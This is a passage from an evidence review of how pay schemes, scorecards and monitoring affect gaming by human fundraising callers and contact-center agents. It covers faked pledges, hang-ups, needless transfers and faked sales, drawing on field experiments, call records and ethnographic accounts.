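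More monitoring can also lead workers to quit. *Money or Monitoring* (2025) randomly varied signing bonuses and the intensity of monitoring among new hires at a Chinese car manufacturer. Closer monitoring raised managers' ratings of workers' performance, but it also made workers more likely to quit. The bonuses led workers to stay and work longer hours but did not significantly improve their performance. A contact center with high turnover would have to weigh the cost of replacing agents against any gaming that closer monitoring prevents.

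### When pledges rise and donations don't

Callbacks can confirm only that a donor agreed to give. *Incentives, Distortions, and Peers* (Gallen, Gallen and colleagues, 2016) also tracked whether the donor then gave. Thirty hired students worked three-hour evening shifts and made about 53,000 calls to people who had once given to a large US charity but not in the past three years. Some callers earned a flat $10 an hour and others a commission of 40% or 60% of the pledges they collected. An experimenter sat in the room but faced away and read a book, so that the callers would feel free to bend the rules.

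Callers on commission made about 34 more calls per shift than callers on flat pay, on an average of roughly 150. They also secured 22 cents more in pledges per call, an increase of almost 50% on the average of 49 cents. But with large gifts capped at $375, each of their calls brought in about 45 cents less in donations, a drop of 17%.

The 17% drop depends on how the data are analyzed. Without the cap, one very large gift makes the difference positive and statistically insignificant. Even with the cap, the drop is significant only after adjusting for callers' experience, and with no adjustments there is almost no difference. Callers on commission also brought in more individual donations per shift, though not detectably more money. The safer conclusion is that a rise of almost 50% in pledges left the charity no better off, which is still a bad result for an employer that paid commission on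 those pledges.

Donors fulfilled only 42% of the 994 pledges callers collected, or about 420. Although the charity wants donations, paying callers a bonus on them would mostly reward luck. The charity recorded donations from 1,788 of the calls, so about three quarters of the donations came from people who hadn't pledged anything on the phone. They could give online or through an old mailing, whatever the caller had said. A caller might also wait months for the bonus. Some of the commission callers did earn an extra 20% of donations made six months later, but the researchers analyzed all the commission groups together, so the experiment doesn't show whether this helped.

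The final outcome is more useful for checking the measure than for setting one person's pay. Over thousands of calls, luck averages out, and an employer can see whether a rise in pledges brings in any money. A contact center can check resolution rates the same way. If agents mark more cases as solved after a new bonus starts, but just as many customers return with the same problem, the agents are probably not solving more cases.

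The recordings help explain where the additional pledges came from. Signs on the walls and on every desk stated two rules. Callers could ask only the person on their list for money, and they could not push a reluctant person into accepting a pledge card, for instance by offering to send one so that she could decide later. Callers on flat pay broke the first rule in 0.5% of calls and the second in 1.5%. Commission raised these rates to about 1.5% and nearly 4%. Both are small shares, but fewer than 2% of all calls ended in a pledge. Breaking either rule let the caller count a pledge when the charity was mailing a card to someone who had never really agreed to give.

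Rule-breaking also spread between co-workers. When all of a caller's co-workers were on commission instead of flat pay, she asked the wrong person about 60% more often, regardless of how she was paid. She presumably overheard them doing it. Gallen and colleagues found no spread for pushing or for working faster. With 30 callers and about three on a typical shift, the evidence is weak, but it suggests that if a center tests a bonus on part of a team, some of the bad effects may spread to the rest.

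Pay also changed who did the job. Of the people assigned to flat pay, 80% turned up for work, compared with 67% of those assigned to commission. When the researchers told several commission callers that they would move to a flat rate, all of them quit. The results therefore describe the overall effect of offering commission, including its effect on who accepts the job, and don't isolate how a change in pay would affect the same person's behavior.

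### Contests and a surprise raise

An employer can rank its workers and reward the best instead of paying commission. Flory, Leibbrandt and List (2016), in *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, hired 81 people in Chicago to each work one evening shift of two and a half hours. Each caller's list repeated a pattern of two strangers, taken from telephone directories, followed by one past donor. The charity wanted new donors as well as money, so it told callers to phone everyone in order. Past donors pledged in 7.1% of calls and strangers in 0.6%. A caller who cared only about pledges would skip the strangers and mark them as "no answer" or "wrong number". After each shift, the researchers compared these marks with the phone's record of the numbers dialed.

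One group earned a flat $12 an hour. Each caller in a second group earned $8, or $16 if she raised more in pledges than a rival on the next shift. A third group had the same contest but learned on arrival that the employer had raised the base wage above the advertised rate.

| Pay per hour | Callers | Skipped a stranger and faked the result at least once | Pledges per caller | Donations per caller | Money received per caller |
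|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 flat | 16 | 50% | 1.25 | 0.13 | $22 |
| $8, or $16 for the winner | 16 | 94% | 2.19 | 0.50 | $75 |
| $16, or $24 for the winner | 32 | 69% | 2.88 | 1.16 | $413 |

The contest nearly doubled the share of callers who faked a result at least once during the shift. This measure counts someone who did so once the same as someone who skipped dozens of people. Half the callers on flat pay were counted too, although they had no money to gain. Some may have wanted to avoid dull calls or look productive, and Flory and colleagues acknowledge that others may just have made mistakes. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, people on a flat wage put their effort where the employer wants it, but many of these callers didn't do so for the whole evening.

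The mark a caller chose also affected her rival, who would get the same list. "No answer" left the stranger on the list, so the rival had to waste time on the call. "Wrong number" took the stranger off, which saved the caller time without burdening the rival, but the charity lost a possible new donor. The contest raised the share of callers who used marks that left strangers on the list from 31% to 63%, and the share who used marks that removed them from 31% to 69%. Striking off past donors they hadn't phoned would have hurt a rival most, but callers did this in only 0.6% of 3,301 opportunities. Flory and colleagues also found no sign that callers in the contest invented or inflated pledges, although nobody would have caught them that evening.

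Adding the surprise raise lowered the share who faked a result from 94% to 69%. Flory and colleagues interpret this as gratitude, with people who receive a gift from an employer behaving better in return, here toward their rivals as well. They also conclude that the raise brought misbehavior down to about the flat-wage level, but the groups, of 16 and 32 people, were too small to rule out a sizable difference. A raise is a surprise only once, and these callers worked a single shift, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasts. *Leveraging upfront payments to curb employee misbehavior* (2019), a later field experiment, found that a cheaper approach, paying part of the wage in advance, also reduced misbehavior. The first portion paid in advance had more effect than further increases to it.

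Donations rose along with pledges in this experiment, unlike in the commission experiment. The rise in donations is weaker evidence than the rise in pledges, though, because the flat-pay group produced only two donations and the contest without a raise produced eight.

### What carries over to incoming calls

An invented pledge is most like a case that an agent marks as solved when it isn't. Both are false records that benefit the worker at first but later turn out to be false. Visible checks plausibly have an effect on both, because the effect requires only that people notice whether their false records are caught. The size of the effect and any particular audit rate could easily differ between the two.

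Customers give service centers a check that fundraising centers lack. The woman whose phone company charged her twice will call again if the charge stays on her bill, without any work by an auditor, but she will probably reach a different agent. Unless the center traces her second call to the first agent and tells that agent, the audit rate that agents observe from repeat contacts is zero, however carefully the center counts them.

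Callback audits are harder to run in customer service than in fundraising. A donor knows within hours whether she made a pledge, while a customer may have to wait for her next bill to learn whether a refund went through. If the center calls too early, it will confirm fixes that later fail. If it waits a month, the agent hears about a call she no longer remembers, and feedback that late will hardly deter people who act on impulse.

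Service agents may also be more reluctant to cheat. Nagin and colleagues point out that their callers had short tenures, earned close to what they could get elsewhere and had only one brief contact with each donor, conditions in which a conscience is unlikely to develop. An agent listening to an upset customer has a stronger reason to care, although she too will rarely speak to that customer again.

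Contact centers pay their agents in different ways. Taobao's rate per resolved chat resembles the fundraisers' commission, so the gap between pledges and donations is a fair warning for that kind of pay. Many agents earn an hourly wage and are evaluated with a scorecard. They are most comparable to the callers on flat pay, half of whom misreported something in one evening.

An agent who takes incoming calls can't skip people on a list, but she can get rid of a difficult customer by hanging up or transferring the call. None of the three experiments measured hang-ups or transfers, or set a target for handle time, so they can't show how agents respond to pressure to work faster.

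## Call and personnel records: hang-ups, transfers and changed scorecards

Contact centers log when each call starts and ends, which agent takes it and whether that agent transfers it. Their personnel records show when they changed how they pay or evaluate agents. With both, researchers can study the hang-ups and transfers that the fundraising experiments didn't cover, among real customers and over many months. These records provide weaker evidence about causes than the experiments do, because centers often change several things at once and rarely choose at random which agents a change applies to.

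### Hang-ups at an Israeli bank

In 1999, the small call center of an Israeli bank got 30,000 to 40,000 calls a month from customers who wanted to speak to a person. *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center* (Brown, Gans and colleagues, 2005) draws on the records of all these calls. From January to October, 7% of the calls that agents took lasted less than ten seconds. The share fell to 2% in November and December, after the center's manager discovered that agents were hanging up on customers to get extra rest.

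*Empirical Analysis of a Call Center* (Mandelbaum, Sakov and Zeltyn, 2001) gives a fuller account of the same data. For at least ten months, the problem stayed "well hidden within the averages" that managers look at, until unusually many customers complained. The monthly average ranged from 175 to 211 seconds over those ten months. It was highest in April, when nearly 8% of calls ended within ten seconds.

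Neither paper explains how hanging up gave an agent rest. But about half the callers reached an agent without queueing, so an agent who hung up would often have had no other caller waiting.

When the hang-ups stopped, the average call rose from 185 seconds to 200. If the very short calls lasted five seconds each and made up 7% of calls when the overall average was 185 seconds, the other 93% averaged about 199. With only 2% very short calls, the average would have been about 195. The end of the hang-ups therefore accounts for roughly 10 seconds of the 15-second rise.

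The other five seconds don't necessarily reflect more careful service, because the mix of calls also changed. Calls for help with the bank's website, which averaged about 400 seconds at the end of the year, grew from 3% of the total to 8%. Without them, the average rose by only about three seconds. The end of the hang-ups should have added nine or ten seconds to the average for the remaining calls, so those calls must otherwise have become six or seven seconds shorter. A manager who saw only the overall average could not have separated these changes.

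The records of individual agents are much more revealing. These five all took at least 14,000 calls by the end of October:

| Agent | Calls, January–October | Under 10 seconds, January–October | Under 10 seconds, November–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17,405 | 27.7% | 0.2% |
| B | 16,109 | 10.2% | 0.6% |
| C | 14,286 | 7.1% | 1.2% |
| D | 22,747 | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| E | 15,943 | 0.7% | 0.5% |

Agent A took about 6% of the center's calls and accounted for nearly a quarter of the very short ones. In July, her worst month, she cut off or lost more than a third of her callers. Her calls that month averaged 140 seconds, against 182 for the center, and only two of the other agents whose monthly counts Mandelbaum and colleagues list took more calls. On a scorecard of call counts and handle time, she would have looked like one of the center's best agents.

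Agent D's share of short calls hardly changed when the other agents' shares fell sharply, which suggests that her short calls had innocent causes, such as dropped lines. The center's overall share was still 2% in December, and much of that probably had innocent causes too.

Neither paper describes what the managers did about the problem, so the case can't show which remedy works. Whatever they did seems to have worked for at least two months. Agents also don't seem to have simply waited a little longer before hanging up, since calls of 10 to 30 seconds made up about 5% of the total both before and after.

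Brown and colleagues add more generally that agents often hang up because incentive schemes put too much weight on short calls or on the number of calls handled. The bank's agents, however, hung up to get rest, and neither paper reports that the bank paid or judged them by handle time. The hang-ups would have lowered average handle time whether or not the bank tracked it. The case is therefore good evidence that averages can hide hang-ups, but it is not evidence that handle-time targets cause them.

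The evidence for that link is mostly testimony. In CCW Digital's *The Unintended Call Center Consequences of the KPI Average Handle Time*, a former head of customer service at Sony describes agents who dropped long calls so that the phone system would record a time within the expected average. The executive also heard some agents hurry through calls as they neared the limit, because they didn't want to appear on a list of slow colleagues. The account gives no count of dropped calls.

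The two kinds of hang-up differ in call length. An agent who wants rest gains most by hanging up at once, while an agent afraid of exceeding a time limit hangs up just before reaching it. A search for calls under ten seconds would have missed the hang-ups at Sony.

### Finding hang-ups sooner

Companies that check their agents' work commonly pick five to ten contacts a month out of about 1,000, according to the conference organizer IQPC, which calls the practice a "lucky dip". It also complains that random picks include as many simple contacts as complex ones.

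At the Israeli bank, about 5% of calls were probably hang-ups, assuming that none of the 2% that remained at the end of the year were. At that rate, by the sampling formula above, five random calls from the whole center would have had only a 23% chance of including a hang-up. About 70% of calls under ten seconds were hang-ups, so three random calls from that group would have had a 97% chance of including one.

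The advantage is smaller for agent A, the worst offender, than for the others. A random sample of five calls a month would have had about a four in five chance of including one of agent A's hang-ups, compared with about one in four for agent C. Random sampling should therefore have caught agent A within a month or two, yet she kept hanging up for at least ten months. Perhaps nobody at the bank reviewed individual calls, or perhaps reviewers skipped recordings of a few seconds because they contained nothing to score. A center that samples calls at random should make sure that reviewers can't discard calls for being too short.

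The bank could have spotted the problem by the start of February, without listening to any calls, by counting each agent's very short calls every month. In January, agent A had 233 calls under ten seconds out of 1,360, while agent E had 11 out of 1,493. But Mandelbaum and colleagues note that centers commonly erased the records of individual calls once they had computed the averages. Many managers therefore couldn't have counted the short calls afterwards.

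Such a count shows which agents to investigate, but telling a hang-up from a dead line still takes a recording or a call back to the customer. To catch hang-ups like those in the Sony case, a center would also have to pull calls that the agent ended shortly before the time limit, and that requires a log of who ended each call.

### When it pays to transfer

A log can show that an agent transfers twice as many customers as her neighbor, but not which of them is right. *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma* (Hathaway, Kagan and Dada, 2023) addresses this question by modeling what an agent should do under a given pay scheme and then testing the model on people.

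In its simplest version, the agent first tries a quick fix that takes time t₁ and works with probability p. If it fails, she can try a second fix that takes t₂ and always works, or transfer the customer to an expert. She earns r for every problem she solves herself and loses c for every transfer. When customers are always waiting, her earnings per unit of time are

if she transfers: (p × r − (1 − p) × c) ÷ t₁

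if she continues: r ÷ (t₁ + (1 − p) × t₂)

Each fraction is her expected earnings from a customer divided by the time the customer is expected to take.

Suppose an agent earns 100 points for each solved problem and has two fixes to try. The first takes 10 minutes and works half the time, and the second takes 30 minutes and always works. An agent who transfers the customer whenever the first fix fails sees six customers an hour, solves three problems and earns 300 points. An agent who always goes on to the second fix spends an average of 25 minutes on each customer, solves 2.4 problems an hour and earns 240 points, so transferring earns 25% more. With a penalty of 10 points per transfer, the agent who transfers still earns more, at 270 points an hour. At 20 points per transfer the two strategies earn the same, and above that, keeping every customer earns more.

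The answer also depends on how long the second fix takes. If it took 15 minutes, an agent who continued would earn about 343 points an hour and should never transfer.

Transferring is less attractive when the queue is empty, because the agent only gains idle time. Suppose nobody is waiting half the time, and the next customer then takes ten minutes to arrive. With the 30-minute fix and no penalty, an agent earns 200 points an hour by either always or never transferring, and 212 by transferring only when someone is waiting.

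These choices are best for the agent but may not be best for the center. The agent who transfers calls sends three customers an hour to an expert, and her pay doesn't account for the expert's time. The center could use the penalty to charge her for that time.

Hathaway and colleagues recruited participants online in 2020 to play the agent and tested whether they responded sensibly to such incentives. The first fix always took 10 units of time and had a 50% chance of working. Participants earned 100 points, worth ten cents, for each problem they solved. Some paid nothing for a transfer, and others paid 10 points, or one cent. The researchers excluded people who failed a comprehension test, which left 273 participants, each of whom saw only one version of the task.

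| Time for second fix | Penalty per transfer | Gain or loss from transferring | Average share transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | None | +25% | 68% |
| 35 | 10 points | +24% | 66% |
| 25 | None | +12.5% | 65% |
| 30 | 10 points | +12.5% | 55% |
| 20 | 10 points | −10% | 29% |
| 15 | None | −12.5% | 36% |
| 15 | 10 points | −21% | 26% |

Participants mostly transferred more when transferring was worth more, as they should have. But the penalty reduced transfers by more than its value in points could justify. When transferring was worth 12.5% more than continuing, people transferred 65% of the time without a penalty and 55% with one, although the calculation gave the same result in both cases. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated the extra reduction at 14 percentage points when both choices were worth the same.

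The extra reduction almost disappeared when the right choice was worth a lot, as the first two rows show. It was also stronger among people who had trouble with the instructions. To test whether a dislike of losses explained the effect, Hathaway and colleagues adjusted for each person's attitude to losses, and the effect remained. They think it more likely that a penalty made the problem too complicated for some people, who fell back on a simple rule of avoiding transfers.

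Participants chose the more profitable option about two thirds of the time, with or without the penalty. The penalty changed the type of mistake they made, with penalized participants more often keeping customers they should have passed on.

In a second experiment with 121 other participants, nobody paid a penalty and the queue was sometimes empty. In the version where it was best to transfer only when someone was waiting, people transferred 65% of the time with a queue and 40% without one. They made many mistakes, but the researchers found no systematic bias toward transferring too often or too rarely. The researchers suggest showing agents how busy the center is, which may steer transfers more gently than a fine.

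The participants earned about $4 for roughly 15 minutes of work, and no customer suffered if they chose badly. They also knew exactly how long each fix would take and how likely it was to work, which a real agent can only guess. So the experiment is better evidence that people misjudge penalties than of how large the error would be in a contact center.

### A bank's transfer penalty

The idea for the experiment came from a mid-sized US bank whose call center serves about 3 million consumers and small business owners. In late 2017 its managers noticed that some agents transferred 4% of the customers who called because they couldn't get into online banking, while others transferred 37%. On April 1, 2018 the managers introduced a new scorecard that affected bonuses and shift assignments. It consisted mainly of customer satisfaction measures, plus a productivity score that now depended heavily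 on transfers.

Over the next six months the median agent's transfer rate on these calls was 8.9%, down from 13.6% in the six months before. Over a full year it was 9.8%, down from 13.9% in the year before. One of the researchers reports in *Tackling Transferred Calls Through Your Agent Scorecard*, an ICMI article for contact center managers, that the reduction lasted well over a year.

Rates hardly changed among the agents who transferred most, those above the 85th percentile, who were presumably the ones whose transfers had worried the managers. The comparison covers everyone who took at least 100 such calls in a given period, 201 people before and 216 after, so some of the difference could come from staff leaving and joining. The bank also introduced the scorecard for everyone at once, so there is no control group to rule out other causes, such as an easier login page that reduced transfers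 in the same months. The scorecard is the most likely cause, given the timing and size of the fall, but the records don't prove it.

The productivity score described in ICMI's article is a monthly average over all of an agent's calls. Each call starts at 80 points. The agent can earn up to 20 more if she resolves or transfers the call in less than 85% of the average handle time for its type, but she loses 20 if she transfers it. The previous score included handle time itself and the time spent on work after the call.

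Suppose calls of one type average ten minutes, which sets the limit for speed points at eight and a half minutes, and that any call under the limit gets all 20. The last column adds a deduction that isn't in the bank's formula, 40 points if the customer calls again about the same problem within seven days. Suppose also that a fifth of customers with an honest fix call again, for whatever reason, and four fifths of those the agent cut off. After a transfer, any repeat call counts against the expert.

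| What the agent does | Length | Bank's score | Average score with the deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the problem quickly | 5 minutes | 100 | 92 |
| Fixes the problem slowly | 15 minutes | 80 | 72 |
| Transfers quickly | 2 minutes | 80 | 80 |
| Transfers slowly | 15 minutes | 60 | 60 |
| Cuts the customer off and logs the call as solved | 10 seconds | 100 | 68 |

The bank's score has an advantage over plain handle time. Once a call has passed the limit, extra minutes don't lower the agent's score, so she has no reason to rush a difficult customer. Under plain handle time, every extra minute would worsen her average.

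When an agent can see that a problem will take a long time to fix, transferring it quickly earns her the same score as fixing it slowly. The managers may have intended this, since they wanted agents to pass on long problems quickly. But the score is the same whether the agent can't solve the problem or it is only tedious, and transferring it saves her 13 minutes of work. That could be one reason the heaviest transferrers didn't change. If the speed points rise gradually as calls get shorter, the quick transfer would score somewhat less than 80 unless it was very quick.

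After nine minutes the incentives reverse. The agent can no longer earn the speed points, and she would lose 20 points for transferring the call but none for trying for another half hour. To protect her score, she should now keep the customer on the line even if she has run out of ideas.

An agent who hangs up on a customer scores 100, the same as one who gives the best service, if the center relies on the agent's own report that the problem was solved. The satisfaction measures elsewhere on the scorecard might catch some of these calls, if the customer gets a survey and answers it. Counting very short calls would catch an agent who hangs up after ten seconds, but not one who falsely reassures a customer for eight minutes and then closes the case. Tracking repeat contacts would catch both, as long as the center traces the second call to the agent who took the first.

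The deduction has to be large because honest agents get repeat calls too. On these assumptions, with any deduction up to 33 points, cutting the customer off would still score higher than a slow fix. With a 40-point deduction, the slow fix scores four points more than cutting the customer off, but a quick transfer now scores eight points more than the slow fix, because the agent who transfers the customer also passes on the risk of a repeat call. The center would have fixed premature closure but encouraged needless transfers. Counting repeat calls against both agents would lower the quick transfer's score to 72, the same as the slow fix.

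The formula also shows that the typical agent gained little by transferring fewer calls. Cutting transfers from 13.6% to 8.9% of calls avoids 4.7 penalties per hundred calls, which adds 0.94 points to a score out of 100. If some of the calls she kept ran past the time limit, she gained even less. Transfers fell by about a third, which is a big response to a gain of less than one point. Agents may have overreacted to the penalty, as the participants in the experiment did, or they may have understood that their managers now cared about transfers.

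*The Gatekeeper's Dilemma* raises the possibility that the bank's transfer rates fell too far. It does not report whether customers who weren't transferred got their problems solved, so the fall could mean that agents made more effort, that customers spent longer with someone who couldn't help them, or that agents closed more cases early.

### A bonus for customer ratings

Other centers have tried to reward service directly. *Making the right call* (Clemens and Sauermann, 2025) studied the Dutch call center of a multinational phone company that began paying agents for customer ratings in April 2011. Until then, team leaders had graded each agent once a year, and the grade determined the agent's raise and a bonus of up to 8% of annual pay. Team leaders had no fixed formula for the grade but typically gave the most weight to handle time and customer satisfaction.

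Under the new plan, the bonus was quarterly and depended on one number. The company called back randomly chosen customers and asked how likely they were, based on the call, to recommend the company to family and friends. It subtracted the share who answered 6 or less from the share who answered 9 or 10, and compared the result with four thresholds announced in advance. Agents who passed one, two, three or all four thresholds got 4.8%, 8%, 10% or 12% of their pay for the quarter, respectively, and those who passed none got nothing.

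Agents could follow their own rating during the quarter but couldn't tell which customers the company would call, so they could only guess which callers to treat better to raise it. This callback audit of service quality is similar to the one that checked the fundraisers' pledges. It also prevents agents from limiting the ratings to satisfied customers, as they can when they choose who gets a survey.

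Some agents, mainly temporary staff, new hires and people with short hours, didn't qualify for the individual bonus. Their bonus depended on their whole department's rating, which any one person could barely affect. Clemens and Sauermann compared the 103 agents who eventually qualified with the 285 who never did, before and after the change.

On average, the individual bonus had no detectable effect on ratings, but it made calls about 25 seconds (8%) longer, from an average of 333 seconds. By the earlier estimate for a large US bank, 25 extra seconds per call would cost $2 million to $3 million a year.

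Agents differed in a way the average does not show. Clemens and Sauermann ranked the agents by their ratings and speed in the six months before the change and split the group in half.

| Group | Effect on rating (scale of 0 to 1) | Rating before | Effect on handle time | Handle time before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More skilled half | +0.051 | 0.448 | +1 second | 317 seconds |
| Less skilled half | −0.037 | 0.363 | +38 seconds | 350 seconds |

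The more skilled agents improved their ratings by about 11% and worked as fast as before. When the researchers split the agents into quarters, the gain came from the top quarter alone. The less skilled agents took 11% longer per call. Their ratings also seemed to fall, but the drop was not statistically significant in the main analysis. It was significant in several alternative analyses, so it may be real.

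Thresholds could produce this pattern. The second threshold was 0.05 above the first, and the third and fourth were each 0.025 above the one before. An agent just below the first threshold could gain 4.8% of her pay by improving slightly. An agent 0.06 below it would get nothing for improving by 0.05, as much as the skilled half did, so she might reasonably not try. But if she didn't try, her calls shouldn't have become longer. Perhaps the less skilled agents did try, by spending more time with customers, but didn't know how to use the time to improve service. Or perhaps they relaxed because speed counted for less than before. The data aren't enough to distinguish between these two explanations.

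There is also a statistical reason to be cautious about the split. The agents who never qualified had nearly 40% fewer rated calls, and their ratings varied almost twice as much from person to person, so luck had more to do with which half they landed in. Afterwards, the ratings of lucky agents in the upper half would fall and those of unlucky agents in the lower half would rise, and both changes would be larger among agents without the bonus. The bonus would then appear to help skilled agents and harm the others even if it did nothing. Clemens and Sauermann do find that, just before the change, qualifying agents had lower ratings than the others in the upper half and higher ratings than the others in the lower half. Their result survives many other checks, and luck may explain only a small part of it, but the finding that the bonus had no average effect is more reliable than the finding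 about who gained.

The handle time estimate has its own weakness, because call lengths in the two groups had already diverged in some earlier months. Another method, which showed no such divergence in the six months before the change, gave a similar result for the less skilled half.

The researchers didn't look for gaming. For instance, an agent could have protected her rating by transferring angry customers, but the researchers report no transfer rates. The callback survey also asked customers whether the agent had solved their problem, but the researchers used the answers only to check their ranking of agents' skill. They don't report whether agents solved more problems under the bonus.

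### How few centers have tested a change of metrics

Contact center managers have debated for decades whether to drop handle time, and the case for adding repeat contact is strong in theory, but there are few published tests of either change. The two banks, the Dutch phone company and Sony did not test how adding repeat contact to agents' scorecards affects gaming.

| Center | What changed | Comparison group | What happened |
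|---|---|---|---|
| US bank, 2018 | Added a transfer penalty, replaced plain handle time with points for speed | None | Median transfer rate fell by about a third |
| Dutch phone company, 2011 | Replaced yearly appraisals with a bonus for ratings | Agents with a department bonus | No average change in ratings, longer calls |
| Sony, undated | Put customer measures first, kept reviewing call time | None | Company reported better service and lower costs |

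The Dutch study comes closest to testing the removal of handle time, but it can't isolate that effect because handle time lost its formal weight for every agent on the same day, including those in the comparison group. The 25 seconds are the effect of basing an agent's bonus on her own ratings instead of her department's ratings. The effect of dropping handle time could be larger or smaller, and it may be part of the trend that both groups shared.

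At Sony, fewer than half of customers felt the center had solved their problem the first time. After the managers changed their emphasis, the center's results on customer measures improved by more than 50% and its costs fell, according to the executive's account in CCW Digital. But Sony also hired a new senior manager, improved its tools and reference material, sent major problems to more technical staff and began rewarding people for acting in customers' interest. Any of these changes could have produced the gains. The account also doesn't report whether agents stopped dropping long calls.

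Centrical, which sells software to contact centers, reports that some of its clients have removed handle time from their agents' scorecards. It gives no figures on what happened afterward.

A company with several sites could run a proper test at modest cost. It would add repeat contact to the scorecard at a randomly chosen half of its sites, keep handle time at all of them, and compare very short calls, transfers and repeat contacts between the two groups for six months. It could then remove handle time at half the sites in each group. Most contact centers already record the data this test would need.

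## What agents themselves report

A call log records how long a conversation lasted, but not what the agent told the customer or why. Researchers have interviewed and surveyed agents to find out, and a few have taken jobs alongside them. Many of these researchers set out to study conflict between workers and managers, so they were likely to notice rule-breaking and to blame management for it.

Some of this work began as a reply to the idea of the call center as an "electronic panopticon", where agents behave because someone may be watching at any time. Bain and Taylor (2000), in *Entrapped by the 'electronic panopticon'?*, rejected that idea and pointed to workers' resistance. Taylor, Mulvey and colleagues, in *Work organization, control and the experience of work in call centres*, studied nine kinds of work at two centers and warned against treating all call centers as alike. That warning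 applies here because the most detailed accounts each come from a single center.

### Ending the call without solving the problem

In *Efficiency, productivity and targets*, Lloyd describes working undercover for six months at an outsourced center in north-east England, where he answered calls for a broadband company. He also recorded interviews with 15 people. One quiet evening, while the team leader was busy elsewhere, the phone system sent his customer support team calls meant for technical support. The first agents to get them told callers that they had "somehow" reached the wrong team and needed to ring back. Soon everyone was doing it, and average handle time fell.

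This kind of premature closure would be hard to spot in the records, because the agents made no transfers and a caller who then picked the right menu option would reach another team. A center that counted repeat contacts separately for each team would not count the second call as a repeat.

Targets don't explain this episode well, although Lloyd blames them for much of the bad service he saw. The agents had no technical training and were enjoying a quiet shift, and the lower handle time was a welcome side effect. They might have done the same without a target. Lloyd doesn't report how many callers they sent away or how they coded the calls. The episode shows how fast premature closure can spread through an unsupervised team, much as one kind of rule-breaking did among the commission fundraisers, but it doesn't show how common the practice is.

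The link to a target is clearer for the notes agents write after a call, because writing them counts toward handle time. Lloyd's colleagues were supposed to record a summary and the resolution, but team leaders pressed them to take the next call, so they often left a single line and sometimes nothing. The next agent, usually under the same pressure, then had to ask the customer to explain everything again.

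When an agent skips the notes, the next agent to handle that customer has to spend time catching up. At Taobao's repeat-contact rate of 43%, skipping a minute of notes saves the center time only if the next agent can catch up in less than about 2 minutes 20 seconds.

The center also had a team that tried to talk customers out of canceling. The target for each agent was to keep 60% of these customers each week, and successful teams won shopping vouchers. Agents made excuses not to take over calls from customers who would be hard to keep. Presumably a customer the agent never spoke to didn't count against the 60%.

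An anonymous agent at a US telecommunications company says that agents similarly learn to avoid hard cases by transferring customers with technical problems instead of helping them. She says they do this to take a few seconds off their handle time and get the monthly bonus. Her account appeared on ZNetwork, and Truthdig's *Why Your Call ‘Is Very Important’ to a Customer Service Worker* credits it to *The Guardian*. It is the most direct statement that a handle-time target causes needless transfers, but it comes from only one person.

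These targets would also reward other behavior. For each behavior, the table lists the metric it would improve and a check that could reveal it. Lloyd saw agents send callers away, skip notes and avoid hard cancellations, but the other rows are inferences from the incentives.

| Conduct | Number it improves | Check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the customer to ring back | Handle time, transfer rate | Tracing repeat calls across teams |
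| Leaving one-line notes | Handle time | Reading the notes on cases that come back |
| Avoiding hard cancellation calls | Retention rate | Logging the calls that agents decline |
| Promising a callback and not making it | Handle time | Matching promises to outgoing calls |
| Choosing a wrong reason code | Whichever rate leaves out that code | Comparing the code with the recording |
| Keeping unhappy customers out of the survey | Satisfaction | Letting the center pick whom to survey |
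| Asking for a top rating | Satisfaction | Listening to the end of the call |

A reviewer who listens to a single recording would probably miss a broken promise to call the customer back, because the agent sounds helpful and the failure happens after the call.

### Faked sales and stretched breaks

Two studies of telephone sales suggest that gaming also depends on what the center checks. *Workplace resistance in an Irish call centre* (Mulholland, 2004) traced conflict at the center to pay, productivity and the intensity of the work. Agents there faked sales calls, according to the summary in *Slammin’, Scammin’, Smokin’, and Leavin’* (Woodcock, 2019), a chapter from Woodcock's 2016 book. They told Mulholland about it with great amusement, but also resented how hard they worked for what they got.

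Woodcock sold insurance by phone at a UK center where faking a sale was impossible. Because of financial regulations, the center recorded every successful sale and its quality team reviewed each one. He has no doubt that a reliable way to fake sales would have become popular, because the pressure to sell was constant. Agents did talk about signing up friends who would cancel before the first payment. The recording would have sounded like a valid sale, so the center could have caught it only by waiting to see whether the customer paid.

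Woodcock's colleagues avoided work in ways that the center checked less carefully. The computers timed each 15-minute break, but an agent could reset the timer by quickly logging in and out when no supervisor was looking. The computers also recorded meetings and training under the break setting, so total break time didn't show how long anyone had rested. When the list of numbers to dial ran out, agents put off telling the supervisor. They also asked questions to prolong the meeting at the start of each shift, at least once by as much as 45 minutes.

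The supervisors also bent rules. They let agents who had hit their sales targets go home early, which motivated people better than any prize. At one point agents were logged in for only 79% of their paid time, and managers banned leaving before the last half hour. Supervisors then began taking successful agents off the phones for "training" that consisted of games.

This fits the cheating condition from economic theory. Agents didn't fake sales when they were almost certain to get caught, but they stretched breaks when a supervisor would notice only by walking past at the right moment. But the two centers also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't prove that the checks caused the difference in behavior.

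The penalty for getting caught also depends on the supervisor. One of Woodcock's colleagues hung up whenever a customer answered. The records showed that he spent no time on calls, and supervisors fired him mid-shift and then lectured everyone else for at least half an hour. At Lloyd's center, a team leader caught a 19-year-old agent hanging up on customers but kept him on, because she was new and wanted to show that she could manage difficult staff. A later team leader was less patient, and the center fired the agent over other infractions.

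Some supervisors also gain from the gaming. The US telecommunications agent expects her manager to ignore the gaming if her numbers are good and she isn't strictly violating policy, because the manager's pay also depends on those numbers. A center that leaves checks to team leaders should therefore also have someone with no stake in the team's numbers review some calls.

### Bonuses, fear and revenge

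The US agent earned $18,000 to $21,000 a year in hourly wages, and the bonus paid for things like car repairs and children's clothes. She writes that at some companies one bad rating could cut a $1,000 bonus to $200, even if the customer was angry only at the company. The lost $800 is about half a month's wages. At 50 to 60 calls a shift, an agent takes more than 1,000 calls a month, so a single unhappy customer can matter more to her than hundreds of others. An agent in her position would have a strong reason to steer customers away from the survey and to ask for top ratings, though she doesn't describe doing either.

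She also reports that the company raises targets if enough agents reach them. At Lloyd's center, a team that answered emails hit its target and got a new one 40% higher. Agents who expect this have a reason to hold back once they have done enough to earn the bonus.

Other agents acted to avoid embarrassment or punishment. Lloyd's center wrote each agent's handle time on a whiteboard, in red if it was above average. A human resources manager there told him the emphasis on targets "drives the wrong behaviours", because agents who expect criticism will find a way to meet the number whether or not the customer gets good service. She knew the center well but had none without such targets to compare it with.

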